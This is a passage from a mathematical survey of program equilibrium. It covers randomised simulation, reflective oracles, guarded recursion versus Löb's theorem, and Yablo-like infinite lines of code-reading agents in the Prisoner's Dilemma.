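When programs share random numbers, Cooper and colleagues obtain a folk theorem much like Tennenholtz's without comparing program text. If the players could reach certain average payoffs by coordinating their actions, perhaps with shared coin flips, and those payoffs give each player strictly more than their threat point, then some program equilibrium using these programs produces them when ε is small enough. This holds for any finite number of players.

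The proof follows the usual one for repeated games. The programs play a fixed sequence of actions whose average gives the desired payoffs. If a player deviates, the others hold that player to the threat point in all later rounds. A small ε makes the game long, so the punishment outweighs any gain from a single round.

A program could also use private random numbers, which the others cannot reproduce. If a simulated program uses private numbers, the program running it receives a special marker instead of an action, and its rule can prescribe a punishment.

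The players can generate the shared numbers without an outside source. Each can choose a random sequence and include it in their program, and the programs can add the sequences together, keeping only the fractional part of each sum. If the others choose randomly, no player can bias the result. Real programs can contain only a finite seed, from which they would generate the sequence. There is then a largest possible T, and a program that could detect that it had reached this value could infer that it was not in a simulation and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues expect this weakness to be hard to exploit if the seeds are long.

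The programs do have to use the same method. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld describes this requirement as a drawback that the original two-player program does not have. Programs with different values of ε still halt, because they all stop by the time the one with the smallest ε does. But their round counts no longer match, so the comparison with a repeated game no longer holds.

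### Three pirates without shared randomness

If each program has only its own random numbers, it can use them for all the runs it starts. Those runs are then correlated with one another, but not with what the other programs actually do. This lack of correlation makes no difference in the three-player game above, because each player's action adds a fixed amount to every payoff, whatever the others do. In other games, it rules out some equilibria.

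Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers enforce a split that leaves every pirate with 9, but a single lawyer cannot stop a defector. With shared randomness, the pirates can all cooperate in equilibrium, because each gets 10 and the other two can hold any one pirate to 9.

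Without it, programs that use one another's code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation. The proof also assumes that programs do not deliberately run forever to punish others. A program's depth is the length of the longest chain of runs it starts. This depth varies with the program's random numbers, and a program can observe only how others behave at smaller depths.

1. Let d be the largest number such that pirate 1's program has depth d or more with probability at least 3/4. Suppose pirate 1 switches to a program that defects at those depths.
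2. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 at least 3/4 of the time, which averages at least 10.5. They therefore have to respond with lawyers.
3. One lawyer is not enough, so pirate 2 must notice the defection often. An unpunished defection gains pirate 1 4 pieces, while two lawyers cost pirate 1 only 1. For the threat to work, pirate 2's program must have depth d + 1 or more with probability at least 3/4.
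4. Now suppose that pirate 2 defects at those depths instead. By the same argument, pirate 1's program must have depth d + 2 or more with probability at least 3/4. But d was the largest number for which this was true of pirate 1, so this is a contradiction.

Tennenholtz's programs can support full cooperation here because they compare text, so both of the other pirates always detect a changed program. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which equilibria simulation can reach without shared randomness.

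### Infinitely many opponents

Cooper and colleagues' proof of halting requires each program to start only finitely many runs directly. In an infinite population, a program that runs every opponent never finishes the first round, although the shared sequence would stop each run after finitely many steps. The method therefore works in such a population only if each agent runs finitely many others.

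The copying line meets this condition. If each agent cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs and copies the next agent, every agent acts, and all of them cooperate. The random stopping selects one of the line's two solutions, but it also makes agents unlikely to respond to a distant defector. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and agent 1,000 is a DefectBot. Under the plain copying rule, all thousand agents before it would defect. With random stopping, agent 999 defects with probability 0.99, but agent 0 defects only if none of the thousand cooperates outright, which has a probability of about 0.00004.

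The proof also uses the smallest ε in the group, and an infinite population may not have one. If agent k on the line uses ε = 1/(k + 2)², the chance that no agent stops the chain is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2, so agent 0 fails to act half the time. With ε = 1/(k + 2), the product is 0, so every agent acts, but the expected number of runs is infinite. A smallest ε above 0 is therefore sufficient, but not always necessary, for every agent to act.

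Simulating opponents cannot replace a proof about all of them. An agent can choose which opponents to simulate at random, but no probability distribution gives infinitely many opponents an equal chance of being chosen. If the agent simulates a finite number on average, all but finitely many opponents are very unlikely to be simulated.

### An oracle that may answer at random

An oracle that predicts programs could spare agents from running one another. But a program that can consult the oracle can request a prediction of its own behavior and then do the opposite. An oracle that always gives a definite answer must be wrong about this program.

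Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve the problem by allowing some random answers. They consider programs that can flip coins, consult an oracle O and return 0 or 1. A query consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. For any program that halts with certainty, a reflective oracle follows three rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
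- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer 1 with any probability.

M itself may consult O, and each answer is independent of the others.

The contrary program queries the oracle about whether the program itself returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and returns the opposite answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, 1 − x would be above 1/2, and the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, which contradicts x being below 1/2. If x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent value is x = 1/2, for which the rules allow a random answer. If the program used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.7, and the program would return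 1 with probability 0.3.

### Why one oracle can serve every program

A single oracle has to handle every program and every query, including programs whose queries refer to one another in circles or endless chains. There are countably many programs and fractions, so one infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 can hold a value for each program and each query. A program's value is meant as the probability that it returns 1, and a query's value as the probability that the oracle answers 1.

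Fallenstein and colleagues define which revised lists are acceptable for any given list:

1. If a program's value is greater than p, the revised value of the query about that program and p is 1. If it is less than p, the revised value is 0. If the two are equal, any value from 0 to 1 is acceptable.
2. A program's revised value comes from its next step. If the program halts, this value is its output. If it takes an ordinary step, it is the value of the program that remains. If it flips a coin or consults the oracle, it is the average over the possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities in the current list.

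A reflective oracle corresponds to a list that is an acceptable revision of itself. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists. The theorem requires the acceptable revisions of each list to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also acceptable. This is why the oracle has to be able to randomise when a probability equals p. If only 0 and 1 were acceptable there, the set would not be convex, and because of the contrary program, no list would be an acceptable revision of itself.

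The list also covers programs that may never halt. Each such program's value must lie between its probability of returning 1 and its probability of not returning 0, so the oracle can assign the probability of never halting to either output.

### Best replies and Nash equilibria

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build agents that choose the best reply to what the others do. Suppose an agent has actions 0 and 1, with expected payoffs u₀ and u₁ on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The oracle answers with the number of the better action, and the agent plays it. If the actions are equally good, the agent may randomise. The constructed program can contain the other agents' code, which contains similar queries, because no agent has to run another's reasoning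 to the end.

A group of agents that consult a reflective oracle always plays a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. If each player predicted the other's definite choice and picked the side that would beat it, at least one prediction would be wrong. With a reflective oracle, both players are indifferent between the two sides and play each half the time.

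These agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they compare payoffs while holding the other players' actions fixed. An agent has to use the oracle differently to cooperate conditionally. For example, Garrabrant's true FairBot uses it to cooperate with the same probability as its opponent.

### Many oracles, many outcomes

There are many reflective oracles, and the same programs can act differently depending on which one they consult. Suppose two best-reply agents each choose left or right and get 1 if they choose the same side. This game has three Nash equilibria: both choose left, both choose right, or both choose at random with equal chances. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it, so which of the three the agents play depends on the oracle.

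Two agents that copy each other's probability of cooperating can likewise end up at any shared probability. Adding the ε rule fixes this for two agents, because their common probability must then satisfy x = ε + (1 − ε)x, which gives x = 1. But if three agents each cooperate with probability ε, and otherwise cooperate only if independent draws with the other two agents' probabilities both come up "cooperate", the equation becomes x = ε + (1 − ε)x². The同 equation gives the chance that a run finishes in a three-player group. With ε = 0.1, the agents may all cooperate with certainty, or each may cooperate with probability 1/9. The oracle ensures that every agent acts, but where simulation might never halt, more than one outcome is possible.

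The same happens with a question about an infinite population. Suppose a program checks agents one by one, returns 0 if it finds a defector and otherwise runs forever, and every agent cooperates exactly when the oracle says that this program returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. Universal cooperation is consistent, because the program then never halts and the oracle may treat it as returning 1. Universal defection is also consistent, because the program then returns 0 after checking the first agent.

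*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that whatever probabilities we choose for a program that never halts, some reflective oracle supplies them. Programs with the right oracle can therefore produce any sequence of predictions, even an uncomputable one.

### Players who learn about one another

Wyeth and colleagues use a shared oracle to solve a problem about players who cannot read one another's code and must learn from past moves. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if they start with probabilistic beliefs about one another's strategies and always choose the best reply given those beliefs. This holds if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning, roughly, that they give positive probability to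 the strategies the others actually use.

It is easy to find small sets of strategies that contain a best reply to any beliefs about which strategy in the set the opponent uses. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such set consists of the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or forever, but defect permanently once anyone has defected. Large sets are harder, because a best reply to beliefs about every strategy in the set may be too complex to belong to the set. For decades, most results on this problem were impossibility theorems.

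Wyeth and colleagues consider the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with a given reflective oracle. This set includes every computable strategy. It also includes a mixture that gives some weight to every strategy in the set, because the oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that might not halt. It includes best replies to that mixture as well, because the oracle can compare expected payoffs and break ties. Players who use this mixture as their beliefs about one another eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game.

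Players who do not know the game may be too cautious to learn what they need if they always choose the best reply. Wyeth and colleagues therefore have them use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. With this method, the probability that a player's strategy is close to a best reply approaches 1 in any computable game with finitely many players. The players need not know at the start that other players exist.

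At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, and so are the strategies that use it. This means an ordinary program can produce approximations that converge to the right values, but we can never be sure how close a given approximation is. Limit computability is much weaker than being able to compute an agent's next action, though it improves on the fixed-point argument, which gives no procedure at all.

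In 2001 Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young proved that small random changes to the payoffs in a game like matching pennies almost surely prevent rational players from learning to predict one another. Players randomise only if two actions seem exactly equally good, and a random change almost always breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this partly by allowing only countably many games, which excludes arbitrary real-valued changes. The oracle also helps, because it affects the players' beliefs through programs that do not halt and can adjust those beliefs until the two actions are exactly tied.

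*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a similar oracle exists for agents predicting a universe that includes them, again with the aim of giving their beliefs a grain of truth.

Wyeth and colleagues assume that all players use the same oracle. They acknowledge that this is hard to justify, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. For independently written programs, the assumption itself provides much of the coordination, because the shared oracle has already selected one of the possible outcomes.

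## How far the proof-based and coinductive approaches coincide

Proof search needs no shared oracle to select an outcome, because Löb's theorem allows only one outcome for a group of FairBots. Coinduction can also allow only one outcome if each agent's rule uses the others' actions only after a delay. Computer scientists call this guarded recursion, and its main rule has almost the same form as Löb's theorem.

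The literature on guarded recursion does not discuss agents that read code, so we derive the applications to agents below from the published definitions and write out the steps so that readers can check them.

### The "later" operator

*First Steps in Synthetic Guarded Domain Theory* (Birkedal, Møgelberg and colleagues, 2012) describes a logic in which a statement can be true at some stages and false at others. The stages are numbered from 1, and stage n represents what someone can find out in n steps. More steps can reveal a failure but cannot undo one, so a statement true at one stage is true at all earlier stages. The mathematical setting is the topos of trees, in which each object is a sequence of sets, one per stage.

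The operator ▷, read "later", delays a statement by one stage. ▷p is true at stage 1 whatever p says, and it is true at stage n+1 exactly when p is true at stage n. Two laws follow:

- p implies ▷p, because a statement that is true at one stage is also true at the stage before.
- If ▷p implies p, then p is true. This is Löb induction. At stage 1, ▷p is true automatically, so p is true. This makes ▷p true at stage 2, so p is true there as well, and so on.

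An equation is guarded if every unknown on its right-hand side is inside a ▷. The equation x = x has many solutions, but x = ▷x has only one, the proposition that is true at every stage. Birkedal and colleagues prove that guarded equations have exactly one solution, because the values at each stage determine those at the next.

Their theorem also covers infinite families. The unknown can be a predicate such as coop(n), "agent n cooperates", where n can range over any set of agents. The theorem does not require an arithmetical formula that describes every member of the family, so it applies even if coin flips determined the agents' rules. A rule may also contain the quantifier "for every agent k".

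On the endless copying line, the delayed rule is coop(n) = ▷coop(n+1), and its only solution is that everyone cooperates. In the final coalgebra, the element "copy forever" was consistent with either action, but with the delay, it must cooperate. If agent 1,000 is a DefectBot, coop(0) is true up to stage 1,000 and false afterwards. An agent counts as cooperating only if its statement is true at every stage, so agent 0 defects.

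If each agent instead defects exactly when the next one later defects, they all defect. As with proof search, the result depends on which action the rule delays.

A guarded solution does not guarantee that a program ever acts. Birkedal and colleagues use ▷ to define when a program meets a specification, and by Löb induction a program that loops forever meets every specification, since it never produces a result that could be wrong. If the agents on the copying line run one another with no way to stop, both "if it answers, it answers C" and "if it answers, it answers D" are true of each of them.

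### Two versions of Löb's rule

The resemblance to provability logic has a historical explanation. In *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack*, Litak (2017) traces the operator's use in programming to a 2000 paper by Nakano, which mentioned the fixed point theorem of provability logic. Nakano said the new logic differed because it was intuitionistic, meaning it does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Litak points out that Giovanni Sambin had already proved an intuitionistic version of the theorem in 1976.

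| | Provability in PA | Guarded recursion |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | every □p is true at level 0 | every ▷p is true at stage 1 |
| Afterwards | □p is true if p was true at all earlier levels | ▷p is true if p was true at the previous stage |
| Löb's rule | □(□p → p) → □p | (▷p → p) → p |
| Does p imply its delayed version? | not always | always |
| When is "not p" true? | when p is false at the current level | when p is false at the current stage and all earlier ones |

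The second row often does not reflect a real difference. *Sequent Calculus in the Topos of Trees* (Clouston and Goré, 2015) defines ▷p as "p is true at all earlier stages", just as for □. This is equivalent to defining it as "p is true at the previous stage", because a statement that is true at one stage is also true at all stages before it.

In both systems, Löb's rule makes equations with delayed unknowns solvable. Litak shows that, given the other basic laws of provability, every such equation has a solution exactly when Löb's axiom holds. Visser and Litak (2024), in *Lewis and Brouwer Meet Strong Löb*, prove that the stronger rule in the right-hand column is equivalent to the uniqueness of solutions. The equation r = (p or ▷r) shows why uniqueness implies the rule. "True" always solves it. If ▷p implies p, then p also solves it, because "p or ▷p" is then equivalent to p. If there is only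 one solution, p must be true, which is Löb induction.

Neither system lets an agent use another's action without a delay. PA does not prove □p → p for every p, and ▷p → p is not a law; otherwise, Löb's rule would prove everything. But an outside observer can sometimes remove a delay. If PA proves only truths and proves □p, then it also proves p. If ▷p is true at every stage, so is p.

Palombi and Sterling (2022), in *Classifying Topoi in Synthetic Guarded Domain Theory*, explain how programmers use this second fact. With ▷ alone, a programmer cannot write a function that returns the first n elements of an infinite stream, because every element after the first arrives later. Robert Atkey and Conor McBride added "clocks" to the language, which let a program remove the delay from data available on every clock.

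### Groups that give the same answer both ways

Suppose that the agents' rules use only "and", "or" and the delay, with every unknown inside a delay. The two systems then assign the same values throughout, with level n corresponding to stage n+1:

1. At the first level or stage, all delayed statements are true in both systems.
2. Suppose that the values have agreed so far. Guarded statements that become false stay false, so the same is true of the levels up to this point.
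3. "True at all earlier levels" therefore means the same as "true at the previous level", so □ and ▷ have the same values at the next step.
4. "And" and "or" work the same way in both systems, so the agents' values agree there too.

This covers FairBots, groups with thresholds, and groups in which each agent requires provable cooperation from everyone else. It also covers a ring of three in which each agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that the next one does, with guarded equations x₁ = ▷x₂, x₂ = ▷x₃ and x₃ = ▷x₁. All three statements are true at stage 1 and therefore at every later stage. In PA, all three agents cooperate by Löb's theorem.

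In a finite group whose rules have this form, each agent's actual action is also the same under both approaches. An agent cooperates if its value never becomes false, and defects otherwise.

The two approaches give the same result for the ProcrastinationBots, each of which looks at how its opponent treats the next member, if they all use PA. Let p(i, j) mean that member i cooperates with member j. The guarded equation is p(i, j) = ▷p(j, i+1), and its only solution makes p(i, j) true for all i and j. The table in *fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case* follows the same pattern: everything is true at level 0, and the truth of each later level follows from the levels before it. That table, however, is for members with increasingly strong theories, which guarded recursion cannot represent, for a reason that also affects PrudentBot.

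The proof that modal opponents treat every InfiniTeamBot alike resembles a proof by bisimulation. In a bisimulation proof, one relates each InfiniTeamBot to the single agent InfiniTeamBot 0 and checks that related agents act alike if the agents they refer to are related. Kramár makes the same check, but assumes that PA proves the InfiniTeamBots alike and then shows that they are alike. The guarded version assumes that they are later alike and uses Löb induction. A bisimulation can relate any agents, but Kramár's proof needs one formula that describes them all, and the check must be provable in PA for all of them at once.

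### Rules that respond to cooperation with defection

The first disagreement involves only one agent. The agent that cooperates unless PA proves that it cooperates has the rule A ↔ ¬□A, and it does cooperate. Its guarded counterpart, x = ¬▷x, has the opposite solution:

1. At stage 1, ▷x is true, so ¬▷x is false, and therefore x is false.
2. A statement that is false at stage 1 is false at every later stage, so x is false throughout.
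3. This does solve the equation. If x is always false, ▷x is true at stage 1 and false afterwards. "Not" requires ▷x to be false at all stages so far, so ¬▷x is always false too.

The two approaches also give different results for the ring of three agents in which each cooperates unless PA proves that its neighbour cooperates. All three cooperate in PA and defect in the guarded version.

The cause is the law that p implies ▷p. If x is true, then ▷x is true by this law, but the equation makes ▷x false, so x can't be true. In PA, the corresponding law would be that everything true is provable. The agent above is a counterexample, since it cooperates but PA cannot prove that it does.

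The same law makes guarded equations easier to solve. Visser and Litak show that replacing the unknown on the right-hand side with "true" gives the solution. For x = ¬▷x, this is "not later true", which is false. In PA, the corresponding equation A ↔ ¬□A needs two substitutions. Replacing A with "true" in ¬□A gives "false", and substituting that result gives ¬□⊥. A third substitution gives ¬□¬□⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥ by Gödel's second theorem, so ¬□⊥ is the solution. Alberucci and Facchini reach the same answer in *On Modal µ-Calculus and Gödel-Löb Logic* with a general algorithm for equations of this kind.

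A direct translation fails for PrudentBot, which assumes PA's consistency, ¬□⊥, when it checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The guarded counterpart of that assumption, ¬▷⊥, is false at every stage. Anything follows from a false assumption, so every opponent passes the check. The guarded PrudentBot is therefore just a FairBot, and it cooperates with CooperateBot, which PrudentBot was designed to exploit. The stronger theories of the later ProcrastinationBots fail in the same way, because they also assume consistency.

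Using classical negation would make this worse. Visser and Litak point out that the guarded form of Löb's rule then makes every delayed statement true. As a result, FairBot would cooperate even with DefectBot.

The guarded laws do hold for provability in HA*, an extension of Heyting Arithmetic, the intuitionistic counterpart of PA. For every sentence p, HA* proves that if p is true, HA* proves p. Visser and Litak, who describe HA*, call it "perhaps, not philosophically a convincing theory" but a useful technical tool.

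An agent that relied on HA* could be badly misled. Consider an agent that cooperates unless HA* proves that it cooperates:

1. HA* proves that if the agent cooperates, then HA* proves that it cooperates. This is the special law of HA*.
2. HA* also proves that if the agent cooperates, then HA* does not prove that it cooperates. This follows from the agent's code.
3. HA* therefore proves that the agent defects.
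4. If HA* is consistent, it does not also prove that the agent cooperates. The agent's search therefore finds nothing, and it cooperates.

HA* is consistent if Heyting Arithmetic is, so it proves something false about this agent. Even if an arithmetic obeys the guarded laws, the guarded solution may not correctly predict what the agent does.

### A chain whose length PA cannot determine

The second disagreement arises in the earlier chain of agents that look for a contradiction in ZFC, and it does not require an agent that responds to cooperation with defection. An agent that finds no contradiction cooperates exactly when PA proves that the next agent cooperates. If ZFC is consistent, there are no such proofs, so every agent in the chain defects.

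If ZFC is consistent, coinduction gives the opposite answer. No agent finds a contradiction, so the guarded rule reduces to coop(n) = ▷coop(n+1), and everyone cooperates. If ZFC is inconsistent, contradictions appear at arbitrarily large numbers, and everyone defects under both approaches.

A guarded proof and a PA proof can proceed in parallel for most of their steps. Let K be the sentence "no number encodes a contradiction in ZFC", and let E be "if K, then every agent cooperates".

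1. Assume ▷E and K.
2. K implies ▷K, and ▷E and ▷K together imply that every agent later cooperates.
3. By K, no agent finds a contradiction, and by line 2 each agent's successor later cooperates. So every agent cooperates.
4. Lines 1 to 3 show that ▷E implies E. By Löb induction, E is true.

If we replace ▷ with □, only the first step of line 2 fails, because PA does not prove that K implies □K. This is the same law that separated the two approaches for x = ¬▷x, although the agents on this chain respond to cooperation only with cooperation.

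Models of arithmetic show more concretely why the proofs are missing. If ZFC is consistent, it has a model in which some number m, larger than every ordinary number, encodes a contradiction. PA holds for the numbers of this model, but in the model agent m defects, and so does every agent before it, back to agent 0. In coinduction, the line contains only agents with ordinary numbers, so there is no such defector.

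Programs of another kind would behave as coinduction predicts. Each agent checks its own number for a contradiction in ZFC and, if it finds none, applies the ε-grounded rule to the next agent. If ZFC is consistent, all the agents cooperate. They don't need to prove that ZFC is consistent, because each chain of runs checks only finitely many numbers.

The two approaches also treat "for every" differently when the group is infinite. Birkedal and colleagues show that if F(n) is later true for each numbered agent n, then "for every n, F(n)" is later true. PA, however, can prove F(n) for each n without proving "for every n, F(n)". The outsider that needs a PA proof about the whole PA-checking chain therefore defects, while its guarded counterpart cooperates.

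### CollatzBot and ProveCollatzBot

In 2015, Kramár published two related agents that use the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if one starts from any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it when it is even, or triples it and adds 1 when it is odd, one always reaches 1. Starting from 3, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

CollatzBot 1 always cooperates. For larger N, CollatzBot N defects against an opponent X exactly when PA proves that X defects against the CollatzBot for the next number in the Collatz sequence. ProveCollatzBot N cooperates with X if PA proves that both CollatzBot N and ProveCollatzBot N+1 cooperate with X.

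According to Kramár, ProveCollatzBot 1 cooperates with itself only if it can prove the Collatz conjecture, so we cannot calculate what it does without knowing whether such a proof exists. But the code makes it defect in every case:

1. If N is greater than 1, CollatzBot N cooperates exactly when PA lacks a certain proof.
2. A consistent PA cannot prove that a proof is missing, because, as Barasz and colleagues put it, a formal system cannot know that it will not find a contradiction. So PA does not prove that CollatzBot 2 cooperates.
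3. ProveCollatzBot 2 needs that proof, so it defects against every opponent.
4. ProveCollatzBot 1 needs a proof that ProveCollatzBot 2 cooperates. If PA proves only truths, there is none, so ProveCollatzBot 1 defects as well.

In the level-by-level evaluation, ProveCollatzBot 1 cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and defects from level 2 onwards, whether or not the Collatz conjecture is true. Kramár's "only if" is literally correct because the agent never cooperates with itself, but we can calculate what it does. An agent with the intended behaviour could search for a PA proof of the conjecture and cooperate if it finds one.

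CollatzBot is closer to what Kramár wanted. Its rule depends on how its opponent treats the next CollatzBot, so it follows the sequence only against an opponent that continues the series of references, such as a copy of itself. CollatzBot 3 defects against its copy exactly when PA proves that the copy defects against CollatzBot 10. The copy does that exactly when PA proves that CollatzBot 10 defects against its own copy. Each step of the sequence therefore adds two boxes. After seven steps, the references reach CollatzBot 1, which cooperates. CollatzBot 3 defects against its copy at levels 0 to 13 and cooperates from level 14 onwards, so it does cooperate, but proving this takes PA+14.

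Any CollatzBot whose sequence reaches 1 likewise cooperates with its copy. If a sequence entered a loop that did not contain 1, the references would form a loop too. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that the CollatzBots in that loop defect against their copies. So to know that every CollatzBot cooperates with its copy, we would have to know that there are no such loops.

A sequence could also grow forever without repeating. The guarded equations would then make the CollatzBot defect against its copy, because the delayed references to defection never reach the cooperating agent. The actual program would defect only if PA proved that the copy defects against the next CollatzBot, and PA might not be able to prove that the sequence never reaches 1. Without that proof, the program could cooperate, which is the ZFC chain's problem with the actions swapped.

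### Which differences change what agents do

Starting from stage 1 instead of level 0 is only a difference in notation. Referring to the previous stage instead of all earlier stages is also only a difference in notation when statements that become false stay false.

The disagreement about "not" comes from representing an agent's action as a statement that can only change from true to false. Coinduction can instead represent the action as a stream with one C or D for each level. For a finite group of agents, the state of the system is the set of boxed formulas that are still true. At each step, the system outputs every agent's action, then drops the boxed formulas whose contents are false at that step. This system is a coalgebra, and it produces the same values as level-by-level evaluation.

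In the ring where each agent cooperates unless PA proves that its neighbour cooperates, every agent's stream is D, C, C, C and so on. PrudentBot also regains its second check, because its consistency assumption is now false at level 0 and true from level 1 onwards. Proof search and this form of coinduction therefore agree completely for finite groups of modal agents.

With streams, it does matter whether an agent looks at the previous level or at all earlier levels. An agent that cooperates unless it cooperated at all earlier levels has the stream D, C, C, C. If it looks only at the previous level, and counts the missing level before the first as cooperation, its stream is D, C, D, C and never settles. Kramár would have liked to build a TitForTatBot that responds to the opponent's action at the previous level. The box of provability logic instead covers all earlier levels.

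Streams do not help with the ZFC chain. If ZFC is consistent, every agent's stream is C, C, C, ..., but the agents that search for PA proofs still defect. They would cooperate if they searched for proofs in PA with the added axiom that ZFC is consistent, because that theory proves there is no contradiction anywhere on the chain. But if the chain were instead built to check for contradictions in ZFC plus that axiom, these agents would defect too, provided that larger theory is consistent.

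## When no outcome exists, or more than one

If three agents in a ring each do the opposite of the next, no outcome exists, because following the rules around the ring requires each agent to do the opposite of what it does. An infinite line of agents can also have no outcome, even though no chain of references leads back to the agent it started from.

### A line in which no assignment works

Number the agents 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let each cooperate exactly when every later agent defects. No assignment of actions satisfies all these rules:

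1. Suppose that some agent n cooperates. Then every later agent defects, including agent n+1.
2. Every agent after n+1 also defects, so agent n+1's rule makes it cooperate. This contradicts line 1, so no agent cooperates.
3. If no agent cooperates, every agent after agent 0 defects, so agent 0's rule makes it cooperate. This contradicts line 2.

This is Yablo's paradox, which the philosopher Stephen Yablo stated for an infinite list of sentences, each meaning that all later sentences are untrue. Karimi and Salehi's *Diagonalizing by Fixed-Points* (2014) traces it to 1985 and turns it into a theorem of temporal logic, in which a formula can be true at some moments and false at others. The theorem is that no formula is equivalent to "from the next moment on, this formula is always false".

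Yablo wanted a paradox without self-reference, and Karimi notes that philosophers still dispute whether he succeeded. Both sides have a point when agents replace the sentences. No agent's rule leads back to that agent. But nobody can write infinitely many programs one at a time, so the agents need a common template, and the template has to refer to itself.

A finite line has exactly one outcome. The last agent has no agents after it, so its condition holds trivially and it cooperates. All the others defect. *Any theory that admits a Wigner's Friend type multi-agent paradox is logically contextual* (2025) makes the same observation about sentences. However long the finite line gets, the one cooperator is always the last agent, but an infinite line has no last agent.

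The contradiction also depends on each agent's rule mentioning infinitely many others. *New Remarks on Yablo Like Structures* (2023) tries to avoid this by adding a second line, whose members we can call messengers. Messenger n cooperates exactly when agent n defects and messenger n+1 cooperates, which is meant to express "all agents from n onwards defect". Agent n then cooperates exactly when agent n+1 defects and messenger n+2 cooperates. Each rule now mentions only two others, but the contradiction disappears, because every rule holds if all agents and messengers defect. Each messenger defects because the next one does, even though no agent cooperates.

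A group without loops can lack an outcome only if some agent's rule depends on infinitely many others. If each rule mentions only finitely many agents, then by the compactness theorem of logic, all the rules can hold together as long as every finite set of them can. Without loops, every finite set can, because we can choose arbitrary actions for the agents whose rules are outside the set and then work backwards through the rest. Schlechta (2025) proves in *Further Comments on Yablo's Construction* that, among loop-free structures of a certain general kind, every paradoxical one contains Yablo's line.

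### Groups with several outcomes

Loops can also allow too many outcomes. In *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) represent a program as a decision tree whose branches carry conditions on what the players do, including what they do later. An outcome is coherent if every action in it meets the condition on its branch. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, there can be anywhere from zero to four coherent outcomes:

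| Player 1 cooperates exactly when | Player 2 cooperates exactly when | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 defects | none |
| (always cooperates) | player 1 cooperates | both cooperate |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 cooperates | both cooperate, or both defect |
| both cooperate | at least one cooperates | any except "only player 1 cooperates" |
| player 1 cooperates | player 2 cooperates | all four |

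Van der Hoek and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, since game theorists accept Nash equilibrium even though a game may have several equilibria. But a Nash equilibrium is a standard for judging players' choices, whereas an outcome is supposed to be what the programs do when they run. If four outcomes are coherent, the conditions don't determine which one occurs, so something else must.

They prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome if no decision depends on itself, directly or through other decisions. One first works out the decisions that depend on no others, then those that depend only on these, and so on. The proof relies on their games being finite. In Yablo's line, no decision depends on itself, but there is no agent to start with because each depends on later ones. An infinite group still has exactly one coherent outcome if every chain of references ends. For example,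 if each agent cooperates exactly when every *earlier* agent defects, agent 0 cooperates and all the others defect.

Van der Hoek and colleagues show that deciding whether a finite group has a coherent outcome is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Their proof translates a logical formula into a group with one agent per variable and one extra agent, whose rule is contradictory unless the others' actions make the formula true. Modal agents avoid this difficulty because the number of boxes limits the number of levels, and each level takes one pass through the rules.

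Agents with the same rule may be unable to act alike. Cheng (2016), in *Some Infinitary Paradoxes and Undecidable Sentences in Peano Arithmetic*, imagines infinitely many people who each say that someone else is wrong. In the corresponding population, each agent cooperates exactly when at least one other defects. If none defected, all would have to defect, and if two or more defected, those agents would have to cooperate. So exactly one agent defects, but it could be any of them.

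In another of Cheng's examples, agents are numbered from 1, and agent k cooperates exactly when at least k agents defect. With four agents, the first two cooperate and the last two defect. With five, the first two would again cooperate and the last two would defect, but agent 3 would have to cooperate exactly when it defects, so there is no outcome. An infinite line of these agents has no outcome either.

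### Yablo's line with proofs

Karimi and Salehi point out that no arithmetical formula can satisfy Yablo's rule. The diagonal lemma does not supply one, because it requires a condition on a formula's code that arithmetic can express, and arithmetic cannot express "the formula with this code is true". It can express "the formula with this code is provable", so the lemma does apply if the agents respond to what PA proves. Leach-Krouse studies three lines of such agents. The names in the table come from the logicians who studied the matching self-referential sentences.

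| Line | Each agent cooperates exactly when | What the agents do | Can PA prove it? | Matching single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henkin | PA proves of every later agent that it cooperates | all cooperate | yes | A ↔ □A |
| Gödel | PA proves of no later agent that it cooperates | all cooperate | no | A ↔ ¬□A |
| Jeroslow | PA proves of every later agent that it defects | all defect | no | A ↔ □¬A |

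The Gödel and Jeroslow lines are both versions of Yablo's rule, but their agents act in opposite ways. Here is Leach-Krouse's proof for the Gödel line, with every step carried out inside PA:

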